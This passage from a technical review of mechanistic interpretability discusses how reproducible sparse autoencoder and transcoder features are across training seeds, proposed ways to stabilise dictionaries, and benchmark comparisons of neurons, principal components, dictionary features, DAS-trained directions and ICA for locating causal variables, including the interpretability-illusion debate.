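Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and the same data, in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. A dictionary's features have no fixed order, so they first had to pair up the features of the two runs. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, running it once on the encoder vectors, which determine when features are active, and once on the feature directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each (an angle of about 45 degrees or less).

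Only 30 per cent of features were shared between dictionaries trained with different random seeds on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features. For Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features, the share was 42 per cent. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unshared features had convincing descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so a feature can be interpretable without being reproducible.

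Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their features, and longer training raised that proportion. Autoencoders with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature had a match in another run. A match required only a cosine of 0.7 between the features' directions. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs) and 10 per cent were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 per cent). The two studies do not conflict, because these dictionaries were smaller than those in the Llama experiment and the matching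 rule was looser.

Removing unstable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much less than removing stable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features, to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features more often responded to details of spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

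Unstable features also had more in common across runs than the matching suggests. Two runs can find the same plane but describe it with different pairs of directions, just as u and v describe the same plane as $x_1$ and $x_2$. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for a second run's unstable features nearly as well as the second run's own main directions did. In a synthetic test, they placed 20 of 100 true features in one plane. Those 20 reappeared across runs about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 almost always reappeared.

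The shared region in GPT-2 is much broader than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60 per cent of the layer's. This reproducible region is therefore too large to count as a short list of concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that other mechanisms may make some features unstable.

Stability can reveal problems that interpretability ratings miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still get high ratings, but very few reappeared across runs. A researcher with only one dictionary can estimate which of its features are stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a classifier using six statistics from a single run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for a ranking based only on how often each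 feature was active.

In transcoders, many of the features that survive retraining each closely match a single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes and counted a feature as a neuron feature if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

| Features in the transcoder | Shared with another seed | Shared features that match a neuron |
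| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

They conclude that only neuron features recur reliably, but in the largest transcoder more than half of the shared features matched no neuron. The table still shows that the neuron basis accounts for much of what is reproducible. This is consistent with the low correlations in Claude, because a transcoder imitates one MLP block, while the residual stream combines the outputs of many components.

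### Units that depend on the size of the dictionary

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary might not contain the model's basic units. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that dictionary features are not canonical, meaning that good analyses would not all find the same ones. The features changed with the size of the dictionary, and a second autoencoder, trained on the dictionary's directions, could split them into further features. Templeton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude. A dictionary of about 1 million features had one for San Francisco, which became two in a dictionary of 4 million and eleven in one of 34 million.

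Retraining at a fixed size would not reveal this dependence. Even if all three dictionaries were completely stable, an analyst would still have to decide whether to count San Francisco as one unit, two or eleven. The choice may not matter for some purposes, since the eleven features may have the same combined effect as the single one. But it does affect the size of a circuit and the overlap between circuits for different prompts.

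### Attempts to make dictionaries stable

Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation may not determine which features are active. Suppose a dictionary contains the directions of $x_1$, $x_2$, u and v, and two features may be active at once. The activation (2, 1) can then be written as either 2 of $x_1$ and 1 of $x_2$, or about 2.12 of u and 0.71 of v. Both descriptions are exact, and they share no features.

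Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs give nearly the same directions and activations, apart from the order and sign of the features. They prove that this holds approximately if reconstruction is accurate, features that might be confused with one another are close to perpendicular, and the data contains enough different combinations of features. To get closer to these conditions, they allow negative activations, add a penalty for overlapping directions, and have the encoder select the active features over several steps.

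With all three changes, two runs on one synthetic dataset chose almost identical active features, with a Jaccard index of 0.997, compared with 0.113 for ordinary TopK autoencoders. The gains were smaller and less consistent on activations from Pythia-160M, as shown in the table, where each row adds one change to the row above.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features |
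| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Several encoding steps added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Each dictionary used 40 features at a time, so an overlap of 0.398 corresponds to about 23 shared features and 0.631 to about 31. The version with the lowest reconstruction error was the least stable. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to difficulties in training, since the same encoder worked almost perfectly on synthetic data.

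Another proposed remedy, the archetypal autoencoder (Fel et al., 2025), is disputed. It makes each feature direction a weighted average of fixed reference points, usually the centres of clusters in the data, though some versions allow a small deviation. Fel and colleagues reported that this made dictionaries more stable. Brzozowski and Chung object in *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) that every archetypal run started with the same cluster centres as its feature directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training.

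They compared the constraint to the shared start alone. Each cell below gives the distance between two trained dictionaries (lower means more stable), followed by the share of variance explained.

| Autoencoder | Image model | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 / 0.573 | 0.200 / 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 / 0.542 | 0.170 / 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 / 0.570 | 0.112 / 0.914 |

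An ordinary autoencoder with the shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and explained more variance. When Brzozowski and Chung trained both kinds on the language model from random starts, the average distance to the nearest feature in the other dictionary fell to about 0.17 for the ordinary autoencoder and 0.35 for the archetypal one. They conclude that the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. The experiments used one class of images, one layer of a language model and the original settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

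Two laboratories that want to work with the same dictionary can sensibly start training from the same point. But the resulting agreement is not evidence that the features belong to the model, because the runs were not independent. The same caution applies to Google's Gemma Scope collection, whose developers told Paulo and Belrose that all its autoencoders started from the same seed. This may have made features in neighbouring layers look more alike.

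### Circuits after retraining

A circuit made of dictionary features consists of units from one training run. If each feature in a ten-feature circuit independently had a 75 per cent chance of reappearing, all ten would reappear in about 6 per cent of new dictionaries. Features in circuits probably reappear more often than that, because stable features carry most of the predictive signal. In the last third of a model's layers, neuron features also make up at least 40 per cent of attribution-graph nodes for all but one of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. In early layers, they make up at most a third.

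The verbal explanation of a circuit might still hold even if a retrained dictionary does not recover the same individual features. Lindsey and colleagues described the Dallas circuit using groups of features, such as the "Texas" group. A retrained dictionary could divide the same region of activation space differently and still contain a group that represents Texas and promotes the output "Austin". No published study appears to have tested this by retraining the dictionaries behind such a circuit and asking people who had not seen the original graph to label the new one.

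The closest test is *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026). Li trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, using six seeds, and translated attribution graphs from one run's features into another's. Much of the graph disappeared when each run kept only its own active features. The missing part was on features that were almost active.

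Such near misses matter in TopK dictionaries because a feature just below the cutoff is set to zero. If a dictionary keeps the two strongest features and the scores are 5.0, 3.1 and 3.0, the third feature has an activation of zero, but a small change could raise it to about 3. On five public pairs of dictionaries, zeroing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. Some of the disagreement between seeds may therefore come from near ties, like the tied attention heads in the Lean models, rather than from different mechanisms.

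Li also tried predicting which features would be active after each intervention, instead of assuming that the selection stayed the same. On one public pair, this reduced the median error in the predicted feature changes from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li used the predicted features to estimate the change in the model's preference between singular and plural verbs, the estimates became less accurate, because the features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the activation than actually occurred.

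## Locating one variable in neurons, principal components, dictionary features and trained directions

Circuits in two bases are hard to compare because each can contain hundreds of units. It is easier to compare bases by looking for one variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. An experimenter can look for the variable in single coordinates, in dictionary features or along directions trained for the purpose, and test every candidate the same way.

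### Swapping a variable between two inputs

The test is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. The experimenter writes down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, picks one of its variables, and runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source. During the base run, the experimenter replaces the coordinates that supposedly hold the variable with their values from the source run. If those coordinates hold the variable, the model's answer should change in the same way as the algorithm's answer does when the variable is replaced with its source value.

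For example, an algorithm for 17 + 25 adds the ones digits, carries a 1 and outputs 42. 30 + 47 has no carry, so replacing the first sum's carry with the second's changes the algorithm's output to 32. The swap succeeds if the model also outputs 32 after it. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the model's and algorithm's outputs match after the swap. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all variables means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the model and the algorithm.

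*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the wrong basis makes a variable hard to find. A tiny network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get $h_1$ and $h_2$, and answers "true" if $h_1+h_2-1.8$ is positive. The input (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). If $h_1$ represented the first input, running the network on (0, 1) but replacing $h_1$ with its value from (1, 1) should change the answer to "true". The answer stays "false", because 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. Undoing the rotation gives coordinates that equal the two inputs, and swapping either of these always gives the expected answer.

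Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such coordinates by gradient descent. It learns $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix $V$, and changes the base activation $h_b$ using the source activation $h_s$:

$$h_b+VV^\top(h_s-h_b).$$

Training adjusts $V$ until the model's outputs after the swap match the algorithm's. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as patching in a transformed basis, with a leftover subspace for activity that does not affect the behaviour. Rotating the $k$ directions among themselves leaves $VV^\top$ unchanged, so the method finds a subspace but no particular basis within it. The experimenter must choose $k$, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

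Geiger and colleagues' experiments show that a subspace can score perfectly without encoding the proposed variable. In a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence entails another, they tested for a variable representing whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They found a subspace that gave 100 per cent accuracy, but it could be divided into separate representations of the two words, so it did not encode the relation between them. In a second network, which compared pairs of objects, the subspaces for "these two are equal" also gave 100 per cent accuracy but could not be divided in this way.

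### The benchmark results

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has one track for circuits and one for single variables. The variable track compares five methods. The simplest swaps the full activation vector. Three others start from a fixed set of coordinates (neurons, principal components or the features of public sparse autoencoders) and learn a mask that selects which ones to swap. The fifth is DAS. The "neurons" are mostly plain coordinates of the residual stream, which in theory has no privileged basis.

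The five tasks were multiple-choice questions about colours, multiple-choice questions about science, two-digit addition, questions about cities, and identifying who receives an object. Mueller and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for the first four tasks and GPT-2 small for the last. They also used Qwen 2.5 0.5B for the colour questions.

The multiple-choice tasks are meant to separate the position of the right answer from its letter. Suppose the base prompt labels its answers A to D and the fourth is right, while the source prompt labels them M, K, T and P and the second is right. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer B, and replacing the letter instead should make it answer K.

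The table gives accuracy in Gemma 2 2B, in per cent. Each cell shows the average over layers, then the best layer.

| Variable | Full vector | Neurons | Principal components | Dictionary features | Trained directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position of answer, colours | 44 / 77 | 63 / 84 | 52 / 81 | 51 / 65 | 77 / 93 |
| Position of answer, science | 43 / 74 | 63 / 80 | 64 / 81 | 54 / 70 | 76 / 88 |
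| Letter of answer, colours | 61 / 100 | 84 / 99 | 57 / 96 | 73 / 90 | 95 / 97 |
| Country of a city | 49 / 57 | 53 / 65 | 47 / 53 | 49 / 56 | 57 / 67 |
| Carry in addition | 29 / 35 | 33 / 43 | 32 / 44 | 32 / 44 | 31 / 35 |

Over these four tasks, trained directions averaged higher than neurons in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and variable. Neurons averaged higher than dictionary features in all 16 combinations that included both. Mueller and colleagues describe dictionary features as the worst method apart from the full vector, but dictionary features averaged higher than principal components in 10 of those 16 combinations.

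Dictionary features are at a disadvantage in this test because the reconstruction error keeps its value from the base input. Even a mask that selects every feature therefore doesn't swap the full vector, as a mask that selects every neuron does. For the position of the right answer, the best score for dictionary features was below the full vector's in both Gemma and Llama, on both sets of questions, so part of the variable may be in the reconstruction error.

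Mueller and colleagues conclude from the neurons' scores that plain coordinates can be useful units of analysis. However, they did not penalise large masks, so the mask could have selected hundreds of coordinates. Learning a mask over randomly rotated coordinates would show whether the original ones are special. One of the trained subspaces was also large. The subspace for the answer's letter had half as many dimensions as the residual stream (1,152 in Gemma), while the one for the answer's position had 16.

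For GPT-2, the measure was the squared error in the predicted difference between the two names' logits. For the subject's position in the sentence, this error was 2.20 with trained directions, 2.22 with neurons, 2.24 with principal components and 2.45 with whole attention heads. The choice of basis made little difference, but none of the predictions was precise. The typical error before squaring was about 1.5, while swapping the position should change the logit difference by about 4.

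### Do the bases agree on the location?

Mueller and colleagues give results by layer and token only for the full vector and the trained directions. In Gemma, trained directions found the variable for the right answer's position first at the correct letter's token, in the middle layers, and then at the last token. They could isolate the answer's letter in almost every layer, whereas swapping the full vector worked only at the last token in the last layer, where success is guaranteed because the model is about to output the letter. Elsewhere, the full swap also moved other information, such as the answer's position.

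For the other three methods, the benchmark gives only the average and best scores. Two bases could both score 80 per cent but in different layers, so these results do not show whether the variable's location stays the same when the basis changes.

The location also depends on the choice of source inputs. In Llama, trained directions seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers when the source differed from the base only in its carry, but they failed completely when Mueller and colleagues used random sources. Mueller and colleagues think the earlier success came from the tens digit of the answer. For example, if the base is 17 + 25 = 42 and the source is 11 + 21 = 32, swapping either the carry or the tens digit gives 32. If the source is 30 + 47 = 77, swapping the carry still gives 32, but swapping the tens digit gives 72.

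### Later entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two later entries to the variable track, both from one team. One passes the features through a small non-linear network during training, and the other uses only a simple non-linear function. In Llama, both raised the average accuracy for a city's country from 58 to 70 per cent. Only the simpler method has a score for the carry, and at 53 per cent it did not improve on DAS, which scored 54.

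Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method may learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the model. The small network did about as well as the simple function, so the network's extra flexibility does not explain most of the gain. Arad and colleagues still call for more controls.

### A direction that works without carrying the variable

Linear directions can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden coordinates:

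$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3=x.$$

The output does not depend on $h_1$, so $h_1$ is causally disconnected. $h_2$ could change the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their difference along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which does not involve $h_3$, is $4/\sqrt2$, so swapping along this direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the base. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source input. The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected coordinate and reaches the output through the dormant one. Swapping either of these coordinates alone leaves the output at 1.

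Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the task of identifying who receives an object in a sentence. The sentence repeats the giver's name, so the right answer is the name that appears only once. Some attention heads carry information about whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use it to pick the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this information in an MLP block between these heads. That block's down-projection maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 activation dimensions are disconnected from the output.

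They compared this direction with one trained on the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's average preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the average preference shifted to the wrong name. The last column shows how often the model's answer changed to the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
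| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything downstream, so the first check instead removed the part that has no effect on the three heads that mainly use the signal.

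When Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, they also found that intervening on one direction in an MLP block could change the answer even if swapping the whole block had a negligible effect. They expect such directions to exist in any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

### The reply and the concessions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that removing the disconnected part would also disqualify $h_3$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Part of this direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, and removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). In their calculation, swapping along the remaining part changes the output from 1 to 1.8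 instead of 5.

Unlike Makelov and colleagues' procedure, this calculation does not rescale the remaining part to length 1. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their case, but here rescaling brings the output to 5, so $h_3$ passes the check. The mixed direction also passes, because its remaining part points the same way, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this example. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP block has 768 outputs instead of one.

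Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the roles in the example depend on the basis. Take the perpendicular directions

$$p=\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2},\qquad q=\frac{(1,-1,2)}{\sqrt6},\qquad r=\frac{(-1,1,1)}{\sqrt3}.$$

In these coordinates, the activation is $(x/\sqrt2,\ x\sqrt{3/2},\ 0)$ and the output is $\sqrt2$ times the first coordinate plus $\sqrt3$ times the third. The supposedly misleading direction $p$ carries the input, while $q$ is disconnected and $r$ is dormant. The original $h_3$ is a mixture of $q$ and $r$. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, even though different components seem to do different jobs.

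The two teams also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues think the search failed because accuracy was only 4.2 per cent, whereas DAS had reached about 85 per cent on a reasoning task in another model, Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components contribute to the choice of name, so one direction that nearly halves the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

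Wu and colleagues concede that such directions will be common in MLP blocks, but consider them ordinary facts about the geometry of representations. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general definition of the true mechanism, and that the block might contain two real position signals that cancel out. They think such cancellation is unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones. As with the random dictionaries in the previous section, an effect that does not require trained weights is weak evidence about what the model learned. The direction in the MLP can control the output, but the whole-block swap suggests that the model does not normally use the block to pass on the position.

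### What held-out tests can rule out

DAS trains its directions on the same kind of swap that the benchmark uses to grade them. This gives DAS an advantage, which the masks over neurons, principal components and dictionary features share. The overlap between training and grading resembles the circularity in deletion tests, except that the experimenter can grade the directions on new inputs.

Mueller and colleagues score every method on examples held out from training. For the GPT-2 task, the private test set also has new names and objects. Makelov and colleagues changed the names, objects, places and sentence templates, and found that DAS can overfit if the training data contains only a few names. But they also measured the misleading MLP direction's effect on these new sentences, so a direction can work on new inputs even if the model does not normally use it. New kinds of source input,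 such as the random sums for the carry, test whether the swap moved a different variable that happens to agree with the intended one.

Two findings that don't rely on swaps also support the residual-stream direction. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction would most strongly shift the later heads' attention from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the trained direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. They also found that the heads known to send the position signal write to the trained direction.

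### Independent components

Distributed alignment search (DAS) requires the researcher to name a variable first, whereas independent component analysis (ICA) uses only the statistics of the activations. ICA first rescales the activations so that their variance is the same in every direction, then rotates the axes to make each coordinate's distribution as different as possible from a bell curve. Principal component analysis could not choose between axes after the rescaling, because it ranks directions by variance.

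For example, suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, have the same variance and are usually close to zero, with occasional large values. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, and is zero for a bell curve. If it is 6 for $x_1$ and $x_2$, it is 3 for the sum-and-difference coordinates u and v. ICA would therefore choose $x_1$ and $x_2$, although all four directions have the same variance.

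*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million residual-stream activations per layer. The standard algorithm converged in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. The number of successful fits rose to 10 when every activation was scaled to the same length and a fit was accepted if at least 95 per cent of its components had converged. Earlier work that favoured autoencoders had used a standard implementation of ICA, so some of the method's poor reputation may come from failed fits.

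Two tests compared independent components with public sparse autoencoders and principal components. The first measured whether a classifier can recognise a concept from a few components. The second measured whether changing a few components affects the classifier for one concept without affecting the others. On the first test, independent components were competitive with autoencoders and consistently better than principal components. On the second, they beat the autoencoders when the number of changed components was small or moderate.

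ICA's advantage over principal components cannot come from having a larger dictionary, since neither method can return more directions than the layer has dimensions. That limit also means ICA cannot recover all the features of a layer in superposition. Liu and Han found that many independent components resembled autoencoder features, but that no single feature captured some of the other components well. They therefore recommend ICA as a first step that takes little compute, before training a dictionary.

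Neither test swaps a variable between inputs, and the 2025 benchmark did not include independent components. Researchers could add these components to the benchmark using the same learned masks, with randomly rotated coordinates as a control. The comparison would show whether directions chosen without information about the variable can isolate it better than neurons do.
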